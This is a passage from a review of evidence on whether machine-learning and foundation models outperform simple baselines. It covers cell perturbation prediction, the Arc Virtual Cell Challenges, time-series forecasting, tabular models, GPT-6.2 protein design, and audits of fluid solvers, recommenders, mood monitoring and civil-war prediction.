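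Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues (2025), a third group, agreed about the metrics but were still unimpressed by the models. *Systema* compared CPA, GEARS and scGPT with simple averages on ten data sets. On the correlation between predicted and measured changes from control cells, the mean baseline beat all three models for unseen single-gene perturbations in every data set. When the team counted only the 20 most affected genes, scGPT won on the three data sets from one study.

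Viñas Torné and colleagues call the shared shift "systematic variation" and traced some of it to biology. In the RPE1 data, 46 percent of perturbed cells were in the first growth phase of the cell cycle, compared with 25 percent of control cells. Many perturbations damage these cells' chromosomes, which makes the cells stop dividing. In other datasets, the shift comes from the choice of genes. If biologists perturb only genes involved in cell growth, most of the perturbations will have similar effects.

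The team measured systematic variation by calculating how closely the direction of each perturbation's effect matches the direction of the average effect. Systematic variation was high in two of the most widely used data sets, including the one with the 124 pairs, and low in the three on which scGPT had done well. Their framework, also called Systema, scores only the effects specific to a perturbation, and checks whether perturbations that resemble one another in the data also do so in a model's predictions. By this standard, predicting unseen perturbations was much harder than the usual metrics suggest. Some methods partly recovered the effects of groups of genes with related functions.

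### The Virtual Cell Challenges

The Arc Institute, a research institute in California, runs an annual competition on this problem. The first, in 2025, used about 300,000 human embryonic stem cells in which Arc had lowered the activity of 300 genes, one gene per cell. Teams received some of the results for training and had to predict the rest. According to Arc's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*, more than 1,200 teams submitted results and more than 300 made a final submission.

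Arc used three metrics. The first measured whether a predicted effect was closer to the true effect of the same perturbation than to those of other perturbations. The second measured whether a model identified the genes whose expression changed. The third was mean absolute error, the average gap between predicted and observed expression across all genes. Almost every model had a higher mean absolute error than the baseline, which predicted the average cell.

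The scoring partly explains this result. Arc did not penalize teams for falling below the baseline on mean absolute error, so the leading teams concentrated on the other two metrics. Some found that making all their predicted changes larger improved the first score, but exaggerating predictions tends to increase the absolute error. Mejia and colleagues criticize squared error because noise in unaffected genes dominates it, and the same criticism can be made of mean absolute error. Arc concluded only that the models did not yet consistently outperform naive baselines on all metrics.

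The winning team, from the company BioMap, combined a foundation model based on scFoundation with simple statistics. The team reported that "purely AI-based approaches did not consistently outperform statistical baselines" on two of the three metrics. It therefore gave its model each gene's average expression and how often each gene had changed in the training data. The runner-up used a plain neural network on averaged cells. The third-place team used a statistical method that combined summaries of perturbation experiments in other cell lines.

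Arc also awarded a Generalist Prize for the best average rank on seven metrics. Altos Labs won it with a deep generative model pretrained on about 7 million cells, which is better evidence for deep learning than the main ranking. Small models also did well. Turbine's *Correcting Cell Count Bias Improves Perturbation Effect Estimates and Virtual Cell Models* (2026) reports that a team called Mean Predictors came third on the generalist leaderboard by predicting averaged profiles. Another team came 14th in the main competition with a model that took minutes to train, according to pablormier's *14th place in the Arc Virtual Cell Challenge*.

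Arc made the task harder for the second competition. According to Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026), teams had to predict the effects of perturbations in cell lines for which they had no perturbation data. They received only measurements of the unperturbed cells and a list of genes, but they could train on any other data they liked. The final ranking combined six metrics.

Arc announced the winners in November 2026. DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), a Chinese-language report, says a team from the sequencing company Illumina won with a score of 0.4399. The second-placed team scored 0.3348, the third scored 0.3263, and the seventh was only 0.0198 points behind the second. Illumina (2026) credits the win to its Billion Cell Atlas, a very large collection of perturbation experiments.

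The cell lines were new to the teams, but most of the perturbations had already been tested in other cells. Of the 300 genes in the test, 277 appeared in public experiments on K562 cells, and 298 in experiments on two other cell lines. The top five teams all started from a perturbation's effect in other cells and adjusted it for the new cell line. Illumina weighted past experiments with methods from meta-analysis, the statistics of combining studies. The runners-up, two independent researchers, used no pretrained foundation model and assembled 222 public data sets from 128 studies. The third-placed team, from the company Xaira, had a foundation model trained on more than 37 million cells, but also combined the model's output with existing experiments and corrected the result statistically.

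This was essentially the approach of the linear model that performed best in the study by Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, and it suggests that copying the measured response from another cell line would be a stronger baseline than the mean. David Burke, a member of Arc's AI advisory board, said at the award event that current models do not yet add much information to such a measurement. Arc's analysis of the ten leading models in the validation round is consistent with this. The measured responses of different cell lines to the same perturbation had a similarity of 0.55, while the responses the models predicted had a similarity of between 0.77 and 0.89. The models had captured what the cell lines have in common but missed much of the difference between them.

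They also predicted changes in too many genes. A typical perturbation in the validation data significantly changed between 22 and 44 genes, but DeepTech reports a median of about 500 for Illumina's predictions and between 122 and 136 for Xaira's. A biologist who used the winning model to choose genes for further study would get many false leads.

### Predictions far from the training data

Three papers from late 2026 help explain when these models work. Gao (2026), in *The Delta Gap*, shows that a high score can mislead. GEARS's predictions had a correlation of 0.977 with the observed expression of all genes on 509 unseen perturbations in K562 cells. Most of that correlation comes from genes that the perturbation does not affect, because genes that are very active in control cells are usually very active in perturbed cells too. When Gao instead correlated predicted and observed changes from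 control cells, GEARS scored 0.076, while predicting the average change over the training perturbations scored 0.267.

The second comparison uses the metric that Mejia and colleagues criticize for favoring the mean baseline, so the size of that baseline's lead may not be very informative. But 0.076 is a poor score regardless. Gao also retrained GEARS to match changes in expression as well as absolute expression, which raised its score to 0.179. The retrained version still trailed the mean baseline on correlation, but it was better at predicting whether a gene would go up or down, with 68 percent correct compared with about 57 percent.

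STATE, Arc's virtual cell model, has an encoder, which turns each cell's expression into a list of numbers, and a decoder, which predicts how a perturbation will change the cell. In *A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) paired the decoder with three pretrained encoders. They compared each pair with a ridge regression (a linear model with a penalty on large weights) that received the same inputs as the decoder.

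The table shows the correlation of changes from control cells, averaged over four cell lines. "Far" refers to perturbations whose effects were unlike those of any training perturbation. The mean baseline scored 0.257 overall and 0.073 on far perturbations.

| Encoder | Decoder, all | Ridge regression, all | Decoder, far | Ridge regression, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SE-600M (STATE's own) | 0.374 | 0.377 | 0.093 | 0.148 |
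| Tahoe-x1 | 0.438 | 0.398 | 0.140 | 0.159 |
| scGPT | 0.337 | 0.367 | 0.071 | 0.140 |

With Tahoe-x1, the decoder did better than ridge regression overall. The regression's simple baseline strength, with the mean as the trivial predictor, was 0.78 with that encoder and above 1 with the other two. On the far perturbations, the regression did better every time, although all the scores were low. The regression is not a wholly independent baseline, because some of its inputs are descriptions of perturbations that the decoder learned in training. The comparison mainly shows that the decoder's many layers add little to those descriptions.

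Zhang and colleagues found a reason in the decoder's first layer. For a given perturbation, this layer adds nearly the same vector, or list of numbers, to every cell, and perturbations differ almost entirely in the vector's direction. Between 4 and 32 directions, all determined by the training data, were enough to preserve the decoder's accuracy. The decoder predicts a new perturbation well if its effect lies along one of these directions, and poorly otherwise. Lowering the activity of *RPL6*, a gene that encodes part of the cell's protein-making machinery, has much the same effect as lowering that of related genes in the training data, and all three versions predicted it well. None did well on *SNAPC5*, which has no close relative in the training data.

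This also helps users tell which predictions to trust. The team measured how far each predicted effect was from the nearest effect in the training data, which requires no new experiment. The rank correlation between this distance and the prediction's accuracy averaged 0.81 in magnitude, where 1 is perfect. A user could then discard the predictions most likely to be wrong, though these are also the ones where a model would be most useful.

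The strongest result for a foundation model so far came on December 1, 2026, in *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh et al., 2026). CellGemma is a language model from Google DeepMind and its partners, trained on more than 564 million cell profiles. Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues tested it in 32 settings, on drugs and immune signals as well as genes. Noise in the experiments limits how much signal any model can recover, so they expressed scores as a share of that limit. CellGemma scored 49 percent, the mean baseline 33 percent, and the best earlier model with similarly broad coverage 31 percent.

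CellGemma is therefore the only model this broad in the comparison to beat the mean baseline, which scores about two thirds as high. It does so partly by building on that baseline. The developers trained it to predict how each response differs from the average one, so it doesn't have to learn the shift that the responses share. They also used it to search for ways to make thyroid cancer cells display more of a protein that engineered immune cells can recognize. In laboratory tests, some of the compounds they found this way increased the protein and helped the immune cells kill the cancer cells, although the effects varied between cell lines.

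## Language models against specialized models on tables, time series and proteins

Most of the earthquake and cell models came from researchers working on a single scientific problem. Developers of general language models, by contrast, train them mainly on text, and other people then try them on tasks that have little to do with text, such as forecasting electricity demand or filling in a column of a medical table.

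### Forecasting with the language model taken out

A time series is a run of measurements in order, such as a city's hourly electricity use. By 2022, transformers had become a favored way to forecast many steps ahead. These were not language models, since their developers trained them on the measurements themselves. Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, compared them with a linear model that they called "embarrassingly simple":

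forecast for step *h* = *b*ₕ + *w*ₕ₁*x*₁ + *w*ₕ₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₕₙ*x*ₙ

Here *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the last *n* measurements, and each future step *h* has its own constant *b* and weights *w*. A model that uses the past 96 hours to forecast the next 24 has only 24 × 96 = 2,304 weights and 24 constants. *QuLTSF* (2024), a later forecasting paper, describes two variants. One subtracts the latest measurement from the inputs and adds it back to the forecast, which helps when the series has drifted up or down. The other uses a moving average to split the series into a smooth trend and a repeating remainder, and fits a linear model to each.

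The linear models beat the transformers, and by a large margin according to *Revisiting Long-term Time Series Forecasting* (2023). That paper traces much of the linear models' success to repeating patterns in the data. If every day's electricity use resembles the day before, a linear model can forecast well by putting a weight of 1 on the measurement from 24 hours before the target and 0 on everything else. The transformers' earlier reputation may have rested on an uneven comparison. They forecast all future steps in one pass, whereas many older methods use each forecast as an input to the next, so errors build up. The linear models also forecast in one pass, so the transformers did not have that advantage over them.

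Zeng and colleagues offered the model as a baseline for others to beat. They acknowledged that a single linear layer forecasts poorly when a series suddenly changes its behavior, when a series doesn't repeat, or when several series repeat at different intervals.

Other researchers then built forecasting systems around pretrained language models, reasoning that a model that has learned to continue sentences might also be good at continuing sequences of numbers. Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, examined three widely used systems of this kind, Time-LLM, GPT4TS and CALF. In each, input layers turn the measurements into a form the language model can process, and a final layer turns its output into a forecast. The team made three altered versions of each system. One had no language model, so the encoded measurements went straight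 to the final layer. The other two replaced the language model with a single small untrained layer or block. They then trained the altered systems on the forecasting data.

*The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026), a review of such comparisons, summarizes the results from Tan and colleagues. Across 13 data sets and two error measures, the versions without a language model were more accurate in most comparisons. They also had far fewer parameters and took up to a thousand times less time to train and run. When Tan and colleagues kept the language models but reset their weights to random values, erasing what they had learned from text, the forecasts were as good or better.

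Removing a part like this is called an ablation, a baseline test in which the baseline is the same system without the part. When researchers compare two whole systems, the winner may owe its lead to better scaling of the inputs or to more tuning. An ablation keeps these the same, so any difference in accuracy must come from the missing part. In the terms used earlier, the stripped-down system is the simple model, and a simple baseline strength of 1 or more means that the language model added nothing to accuracy. An ablation works only if nothing else changes. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, points out that removing the language model while also changing the preprocessing or the tuning budget tests a different system.

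An ablation doesn't show whether the original system was good, because both versions might perform worse than a linear model. The survey therefore recommends also comparing such systems with purpose-built numerical forecasters. Because the altered systems were trained separately, the experiment shows that the language model was unnecessary, but not that the original systems made no use of it.

The result is clear for the three systems tested, but Rezaee considers it an open question whether it holds for other designs. The result also concerns series of numbers, and a language model has a more obvious advantage when the useful information is in words, such as an announcement that a factory will close, which would lower electricity demand. According to the survey, the evidence on language models in forecasting is mixed.

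Pretraining on time series has worked better for forecasting than pretraining on text. Several recent models learn from large collections of time series and can then forecast a new series without being fitted to it. Chronos, one of the best known, uses a network design made for text but trains only on measurements, which are rounded to a fixed set of levels. TiRex, which Rezaee credits with state-of-the-art results on the forecasting benchmark GIFT-Eval, contains no language model either. A newer model, Chronicle, learns from text and time series together from the start, which is a different approach from the one Tan and colleagues tested. It is small, and nobody has replicated its results.

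How much these forecasting models improve on simple methods depends partly on how much history the user has. A linear model needs enough history to fit its weights, so a shop with thousands of products and a few weeks of sales for each might prefer a pretrained model even if the two were equally accurate on longer series. But an audit found data leakage in the benchmarks for these models, which inflates a pretrained model's scores much more than those of a linear model fitted from scratch. Rezaee also describes the pretrained models as fragile outside familiar domains. Anyone with a long history for their own series can fit a linear model in moments and compare the two on that data, which seems a better guide than the leaderboard.

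### Trees and TabPFN

In a typical table, each row is a case, such as a patient, and the task is to predict one column from the others. For years the standard tool for this was the tree ensemble. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about a row, such as whether the patient is over 60 and whether a blood test is above some level, and each path through the questions ends in a prediction. A single tree is crude, so an ensemble adds up hundreds. In gradient boosting, the most successful version, each new tree learns to predict the errors that the earlier trees left:

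prediction = starting value + η × (tree 1 + tree 2 + … + tree *M*)

The factor η, often around 0.1, limits the influence of any single tree. Suppose the starting value for a house is the average price of $300,000 and the real price is $360,000. If the first tree estimates that houses like this one sell for $50,000 above the average, the prediction rises by a tenth of that, to $305,000. The next tree is then trained to predict the remaining $55,000.

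Trees suit tables partly because they can reproduce sharp thresholds exactly, such as a discount that starts at age 65. A tree can also ignore a useless column by never splitting on it, and it works equally well whether a column is in grams or kilograms. Neural networks do well on images largely because neighboring pixels are related, but the columns of a table usually have no such layout. The inputs to the aftershock network also lacked this kind of layout.

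TabPFN, the model that ended the lead of tree-based models on small tables, is also a neural network. It is a transformer, but it doesn't use text at any stage. Its developers pretrained it on an enormous number of artificial tables, each following a randomly generated rule, to predict hidden values from the rows where it could see the answer. It can then do the same with a real table. The user supplies the labeled rows and the new rows together, and TabPFN returns predictions without any training on that table.

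According to Rezaee, TabPFN outperformed boosted trees on small data sets. It also matched software that automatically chooses and tunes a model, at a reported 230 times the speed. Its successors handle tables of up to 10,000 rows. TabPFN is hard to classify as either general or narrow. It works on any small table, whether about loans or tumors, and can also forecast time series if the inputs are prepared, but it is far narrower than a chatbot. To be shown to be good at tables, a language model now has to beat a strong pretrained model as well as boosted trees.

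*TabArena* (Erickson et al., 2025) compared 16 models, including tree-based models and newer ones, on 51 data sets chosen from 1,053 candidates. The comparison took about 25 million runs and some 15 years of computing time. On small data sets, foundation models matched or beat boosted trees, as did TabM and RealMLP, two neural networks that were not pretrained on other tables. These results describe the field as of June 2025, and the team plans to update TabArena as new models appear.

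Two features of TabArena affect how to read it. As *Position* (2026), a paper about state-of-the-art claims, notes, a model reaches its full potential there only when the evaluators average several differently tuned versions of it. A boosted-tree model with factory settings would be a weaker baseline than the one TabArena uses. The leaderboard also ranks models by Elo rating, the system that chess uses. With the usual scale, the probability that model A beats model B on a data set is:

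1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

A lead of 100 Elo points means that the higher-rated model wins about 64 percent of the time. But Elo measures how often a model wins, not by how much, so a model that is slightly better on most data sets can have as large a lead as one that is much better. Anyone deciding whether to replace a working tree model needs to see the underlying errors.

TabArena's tables are small to medium-sized, and their training and test rows come from the same population. Rezaee cites a broader evaluation of 142 data sets, some of which test models on later periods or different groups than the training data covers. Pretrained table models were strongest on tables like TabArena's, but trees and ordinary neural networks were competitive or better on the others. A bank that trains a model on last year's applicants and uses it to lend to next year's is also applying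 it to a later period, and Hand's warning about credit scoring applies there too.

### Language models on tables

A language model can also predict a missing value in a table if each row is written out as a sentence, as in TabLLM and LIFT. This approach has an advantage when labeled examples are extremely scarce. With four labeled patients, a tree ensemble has almost nothing to learn from, but a language model can use facts from its training text, such as that smoking damages the lungs. The advantage shrinks as labels accumulate, and boosted trees then overtake the language model with much less computation.

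Later work casts doubt on a stronger claim about Tabula-8B, a language model trained further on tables. Its developers reported that it was 5 to 15 percentage points more accurate than TabPFN and XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree program. Other researchers then trained the same underlying language model to follow instructions, without showing it any tables. Rezaee reports that this version reached 92.2 percent of Tabula-8B's average accuracy on classification tasks. The researchers also found test data in Tabula-8B's training set that the usual duplicate checks had missed.

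The 92.2 percent is measured from zero rather than from chance. If Tabula-8B scored 80 percent on a set of balanced yes-or-no tasks, the other version would score about 74 percent. Chance on these tasks is 50 percent, so the other version would get about 24 of Tabula-8B's 30 points above chance, a simple baseline strength of 0.79. Training on tables could therefore account for about a fifth of the gain over guessing, and leaked test data could account for some of that fifth.

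Leakage of test data into training data is a recurring problem because popular practice tables are widely available online. One audit found contamination in four of eight widely used benchmarks for tables. Another study found that language models had memorized well-known data sets and did poorly on statistical problems they had to solve from the examples alone, especially when the data had many columns.

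### What Rezaee's review of 186 papers found

Rezaee looked for the same pattern in 186 papers from 2016 to 2026 on nine kinds of data, including images, molecules and computer code. Rezaee's main finding is that none of the evidence for language models replacing specialized models in general holds up when researchers test whether the language model uses the structure of the data. Where a language model appeared to match a specialized one, Rezaee attributes the result to extra information, leaked test data, or computation that another program did.

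Graphs, which are networks of linked points, can be used to test how well a model handles structure. The answer to a question about a graph shouldn't depend on how someone describes it, and specialized graph networks give the same answer whatever order the points are listed in. In one study, researchers kept the graph, the question and the language model the same and changed only how they wrote the graph out as text. Accuracy changed by between 4.8 and 61.8 percentage points, depending on the task. Extra information can also skew a comparison. A system called SimKGC beat specialized methods at filling in missing links between facts, but it could read written descriptions of the people and things involved, and the specialized methods could not.

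This standard is demanding, and it is the wrong one for some purposes. A hospital that wants accurate predictions doesn't need a model that respects the structure of a table, as long as the predictions stay accurate on next year's patients. Rezaee separates eight meanings of "replace" partly for this reason. Rezaee finds that language models can replace specialized models on accuracy "sometimes", and only with very few examples, and that they partly succeed at working across many kinds of task without redesign. The best result for a text-like approach comes from chemistry, where MoLFormer, trained on 1.1 billion molecules written as text, outperformed graph networks on several tasks. But MoLFormer learned only from molecules, so it is closer to the specialized models than to a chatbot.

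Models built like language models also tend to include parts designed for one kind of data. Some protein models add symbols for a protein's three-dimensional shape to a vocabulary that had covered only its sequence. *AMix-2* (2026) describes a model that handles words and protein sequences in one shared vocabulary. Such designs make it harder to classify a system as a language model or a specialized model.

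Of the fifteen benchmarks that the review relies on most, five report no specialized baseline, and it is unclear whether a sixth does. The five cover questions about graphs, two sets of questions about images, machine learning contests, and predicting what short Python programs do. The omission matters less for the Python benchmark than for the image ones. Part of the Python task is to predict a program's output, which a computer can find by running the program. A language model could at best tie with that baseline, but the benchmark is meant to test whether models can follow code, and nobody proposes using a language model instead of running the program. For images, a specialized vision program might well be the real alternative to a language model, and a buyer could use its score to compare the two.

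Few of the existing comparisons were made under fair conditions. Of the twelve most important to the review, only four reported or controlled the computing budget, and four gave one side information that the other lacked.

The review has weaknesses of its own. Rezaee selected the fifteen benchmarks as illustrations, so a third of them lacking a baseline is no estimate of the rate across the field. One person also decided which papers to include. As a check, Rezaee compared the screening rule with the decisions of an independent rater and reported Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance:

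κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa has the same form as simple baseline strength, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, and here it was 0.53, which is moderate. If chance alone would have produced agreement on half the papers, a kappa of 0.53 would mean agreement on about 77 percent. The rule caught an estimated 94 percent of the papers the rater considered relevant, which suggests that most disagreements were about papers the rater would have left out. The claim that the pattern holds across nine fields depends on how the papers were selected, though the results of individual experiments, such as the ablation by Tan and colleagues, don't. By Rezaee's own account, the evidence for five of the nine fields is thin.

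Rezaee is most positive about language models that operate specialized tools. One such system, MLE-STAR, finds and refines existing machine learning models, and it won medals in 64 percent of the data science contests its developers tried it on. Nobody has yet separated the language model's contribution from those of the tools and the search process, and the same problem arises with proteins.

### Proteins that bind a target

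OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on November 24, 2026, reports laboratory results for proteins designed by the company's general-purpose models. The accompanying preprint is subtitled "Beyond Specialized Models". In the main experiment, GPT-6.2 designed small proteins, each meant to attach to one of five human proteins. A partner company, Onava, made 322 of the designs and found evidence of binding for 35, or 10.9 percent.

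GPT-6.2's result is far above chance, since a protein chosen at random would almost never bind a given target. But it is below the best-known figure for a specialized model, the 19 percent in the original paper on RFdiffusion, which generates protein shapes. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, compares the two. Allowing for sampling error with 322 designs, GPT-6.2's underlying rate would be between 8 and 15 percent, so the gap is unlikely to be due to luck alone.

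The two figures still aren't a proper comparison, because the targets differ. RFdiffusion's developers also used five, but only three of them, PD-L1, IL-7Rα and TrkA, were among GPT-6.2's. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, gives the hits for each target:

| Target | GPT-6.2 designs that bound | Also a target in the RFdiffusion paper |
|---|---|---|
| IL-17A | 18 | no |
| VEGF-A | 8 | no |
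| PD-L1 | 5 | yes |
| IL-7Rα | 3 | yes |
| TrkA | 1 | yes |

Only 9 of GPT-6.2's 35 hits were on the three shared targets. If Onava tested about the same number of designs against each target, GPT-6.2's success rate on those three was around 5 percent. The gap would then be wider than in the headline figures, although the laboratories may have used different thresholds for what counts as binding.

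GPT-6.2 also relied on other models. It proposed the shapes, but a specialized model supplied the amino acid sequences, and two others filtered the candidates before Onava made any of them. RFdiffusion's developers also used other models for these steps, but the ones used with GPT-6.2 were newer, and a better filter raises the success rate whatever the source of the candidates. An experiment like the one by Tan and colleagues would settle how much GPT-6.2 contributes. It would keep the other models and the targets the same and replace only the source of the shapes, once with RFdiffusion and once with something much simpler.

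Other published success rates vary so much that almost any result can look good or bad beside one of them. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* puts the typical rate for standard industry campaigns at 10 to 15 percent, which would make GPT-6.2's result ordinary. The same article reports that 354 of 1,320 designs (27 percent) by two of Anthropic's Claude models bound their targets, with hits on 14 of 15 targets. But those models ran existing specialized design software, so their result is evidence of how well language models use such tools. Developers of specialized models have sometimes made fairer comparisons. *Latent-X* (2025) reports higher hit rates and tighter binding than the specialized models RFdiffusion and AlphaProteo under identical conditions.

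OpenAI's other laboratory results have higher success rates but need a different baseline. When GPT-6.2 rewrote the binding parts of existing antibodies and antibody fragments, 128 of 182 new versions (70 percent) still bound in one set and 179 of 272 (66 percent) in another. Because the originals already bound their targets, leaving them unchanged would score close to 100 percent, and making a few cautious changes might score nearly as well. The rates therefore mean little without knowing how much GPT-6.2 changed. A suitable baseline would be a specialized model that made equally large changes to the same antibodies.

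Results from computer tests in the same preprint varied widely by task. On a test of designing proteins around a given structural feature, 43.7 percent of the designs from an unreleased OpenAI model met the requirements, compared with 27.8 percent for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2, the model behind the laboratory results, scored slightly below RFdiffusion. On a test of how small molecules fit into proteins, GPT-6.2 scored 93 percent and the specialized program DiffDock-L scored 50 percent. Faisal notes that OpenAI itself cautions that memorization may have raised some scores, because the test structures were public. Beating DiffDock-L also doesn't show that GPT-6.2 would beat the best program for that task.

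OpenAI's models did worst at predicting a protein's shape from its sequence, the problem that first made specialized protein models famous. The usual score runs from 0 to 1, and a value above 0.5 generally means the prediction has the right overall fold. OpenAI's best internal model averaged 0.38, while the specialized model ESMFold2 averaged 0.93.

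## Audits of published results: how often a simple baseline was missing or weak

The aftershock network and the cell models drew attention partly because people disputed them, so we can't use them to estimate how common weak baselines are. That requires reviewing a whole literature with fixed rules for which papers to include. Researchers have done this in several largely unrelated fields.

### Equations for fluids

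Engineers describe the flow of air, water or plasma with partial differential equations, which relate changes across space to changes over time. Few of these equations can be solved exactly in practice, so a program called a solver divides space into a grid and time into short steps, and calculates an approximate answer. Mathematicians have spent decades making solvers faster, and more recently other researchers have trained neural networks to give the answer faster still.

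McGreivy and Hakim, two plasma physicists at Princeton, tried to find every such article that compared its method's speed with a standard solver's. They went through everything published since 2016 by every author they knew of in the area, added co-authors as they found them, and checked everything that cited either of two well-known papers. By April 2023 they had 358 candidates, of which 82 met their criteria. Researchers claimed in 76 of the 82 that machine learning had outperformed the standard solver, and reported in only four that it had done worse.

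They judged those 76 articles by two rules. The comparison had to be at equal accuracy or equal running time, and the solver had to be efficient for the equation. Sixty articles (79 percent) broke at least one rule. Two more were doubtful, and the 14 that passed tended to report smaller gains.

An invented example shows how much the first rule matters. A solver takes 100 seconds on a fine grid and has an error of 0.1 percent, while a network takes 1 second and has an error of 1.6 percent. The solver can also run on a coarser grid. In two dimensions, doubling the cell width cuts the number of cells to a quarter and usually lets the solver take time steps twice as long, so the run takes an eighth of the time. With a common type of solver, the error becomes four times as large.

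| Method | Error | Time | Network's apparent speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver, fine grid | 0.1% | 100 s | 100 times |
| Solver, cells twice as wide | 0.4% | 12.5 s | 12.5 times |
| Solver, cells four times as wide | 1.6% | 1.6 s | 1.6 times |
| Network | 1.6% | 1 s | |

At equal accuracy, the network is 1.6 times as fast as the solver. The rest of the hundredfold speedup comes from comparing a rough answer from the network with a precise one from the solver. The solver itself runs 64 times as fast when it computes an equally rough answer.

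The second rule can matter as much, because a well-chosen algorithm may be orders of magnitude faster than a poor one on the same equation. McGreivy and Hakim reran ten results, most of them from highly cited articles, against stronger baselines. In nine cases the new baseline was at least 100 times faster than the old one, and in seven it beat the machine learning method. Four of the ten were:

| Problem | Reported result for machine learning | Result against the stronger baseline |
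|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional flow, Fourier neural operator | up to 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| Two-dimensional flow, another network | 40 to 80 times faster | slightly slower |
| Burgers' equation, a simplified model of flow | up to 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Poisson's equation, often used to find the pressure | up to 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |

The most cited article in the review introduced the Fourier neural operator. Its developers had compared the network with a solver that used a grid of 256 by 256 cells, but McGreivy and Hakim used a more sophisticated method that needed only 7 by 7 cells. The network was still faster, though it ran on a graphics processor and the solver ran on a laptop CPU.

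McGreivy and Hakim also suspected that researchers were leaving out bad results. Specialists know that physics-informed neural networks, a popular type, are much slower than standard solvers, often taking hours or days instead of minutes or less. McGreivy and Hakim had excluded these networks from the main review for that reason. To test their suspicion, they collected 60 articles whose authors had checked such a network's accuracy against a standard solver, and so must have seen how long the solver took. Only 8 percent of these articles compared the speeds in the abstract, and only 12 percent did so anywhere. Among the 76 articles that claimed a win, 80 percent gave the comparison in the abstract.

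A separate sample of 232 abstracts fits the same pattern. Researchers mentioned only positive results in 220 of them and only negative results in none. Three articles in the main review had a strong baseline in the text and a weaker one in the abstract.

These verdicts depend on two people's judgment, and one of them, McGreivy, describes in *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype* starting out as an optimist about the technology and getting disappointing results in plasma physics. But the pair published their code and wrote to every article's authors. They received 15 replies about 23 articles. Seven replies agreed with them and six disagreed, and they changed seven entries as a result. When they were unsure about an article, they gave it a passing verdict.

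The 79 percent may understate how often a strong baseline is absent. McGreivy and Hakim excluded articles that compared a network only with other networks, or with nothing, because those articles had no standard solver to judge.

### Recommendations, moods and civil wars

Three older audits found related problems in fields far from physics. The first covers recommender systems, which suggest films, products or articles to users. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) collected 18 papers on deep learning recommenders from four leading conferences between 2015 and 2018. Using the original code and data, they could reproduce the results of only seven, which they then tested against simple methods they had tuned.

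One of the simple methods recommends items similar to those a user already likes. Two films count as similar if many of the same people watched both:

similarity of A and B = people who watched both ÷ (√(viewers of A × viewers of B) + *h*)

The constant *h* shows why tuning matters. Suppose 100 people watched film A, 400 watched film B, and 80 watched both. With *h* = 0, their similarity is 80/200, or 0.4. If only one person watched two other films, and it was the same person, their similarity would be 1, the highest possible, on almost no evidence. Setting *h* to 40 lowers the first similarity from 0.4 to 0.33 and the second from 1 to 0.02.

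The developers of one of the seven networks had compared it with this method but left out *h*, and the network scored higher. After Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues tuned the method, it put the right item among its first five suggestions slightly more often than the network on two of three data sets. On the third, recommending the most popular items to everyone worked best, succeeding for 54 percent of users, compared with 42 percent for the network.

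Simple methods often beat six of the seven networks. The seventh, Mult-VAE, was 10 to 20 percent more accurate than the best of the simplest methods, but it did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model. *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), a longer follow-up, found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible networks.

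Comparing neural networks with each other helped to hide this. A 2018 network for recommending scientific papers consistently beat a well-known one from 2015. On one data set, the older network found 5.4 percent of the relevant papers in its first 50 suggestions and the newer one found 7.7 percent, but a simple similarity method with access to the same kinds of information found 18.4 percent. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues call improvements like the newer network's "phantom progress".

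In research on mood monitoring, which tries to tell from a phone or watch whether its owner is stressed or unhappy, the missing baseline was usually each person's own average rating, which is even simpler. Suppose Anna rates her stress at about 1 out of 5 every day and Ben rates his at about 5. A program that predicts the average of 3 for both is off by about 2 points every day. A program that only recognizes whose phone it is can be almost perfect without learning anything about what makes a day stressful.

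DeMasi, Kording and Recht (2017), in *Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning*, call the guess that people are always in their own usual state the personal baseline. It can explain more than 80 percent of the variation in some mood measures across a population. About 77 percent of the studies they reviewed did not report it, so readers couldn't tell whether the algorithms had learned more than who was who. They propose reporting "user lift" instead:

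user lift = error of the personal baseline − error of the model

DeMasi and colleagues then built their own models from the phone locations of 15 students in one data set and 31 people in another. The models did much better than guessing the same state for everybody. Compared with the personal baseline, their error in predicting stressful days was 0.1 percentage points lower in the first data set and 1.8 points lower in the second, and their error in predicting happy days was 2.2 points higher. None of these differences was statistically distinguishable from zero. However, the participants were not psychiatric patients, and people with mood disorders may vary more from day to day, which would make the personal baseline easier to beat.

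Political scientists who predict civil wars did have a reasonable baseline, logistic regression. Several papers reported that complex models, such as large collections of decision trees, were far better at predicting where a war would break out. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, narrowed 124 papers to the 12 that predicted civil war on separate test data and shared all their code and data. They found data leakage in four, all published in leading journals, and these were the only four that claimed an advantage for complex models.

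The errors were easy to make because country statistics have many gaps, which researchers often fill with estimates based on the rest of the data. If they do this before setting the test cases aside, information from the test cases leaks into the training data. Three of the papers had this kind of problem, and in the fourth, some of the inputs were stand-ins for the outcome. Leakage helped logistic regression too, but it helped the complex models more.

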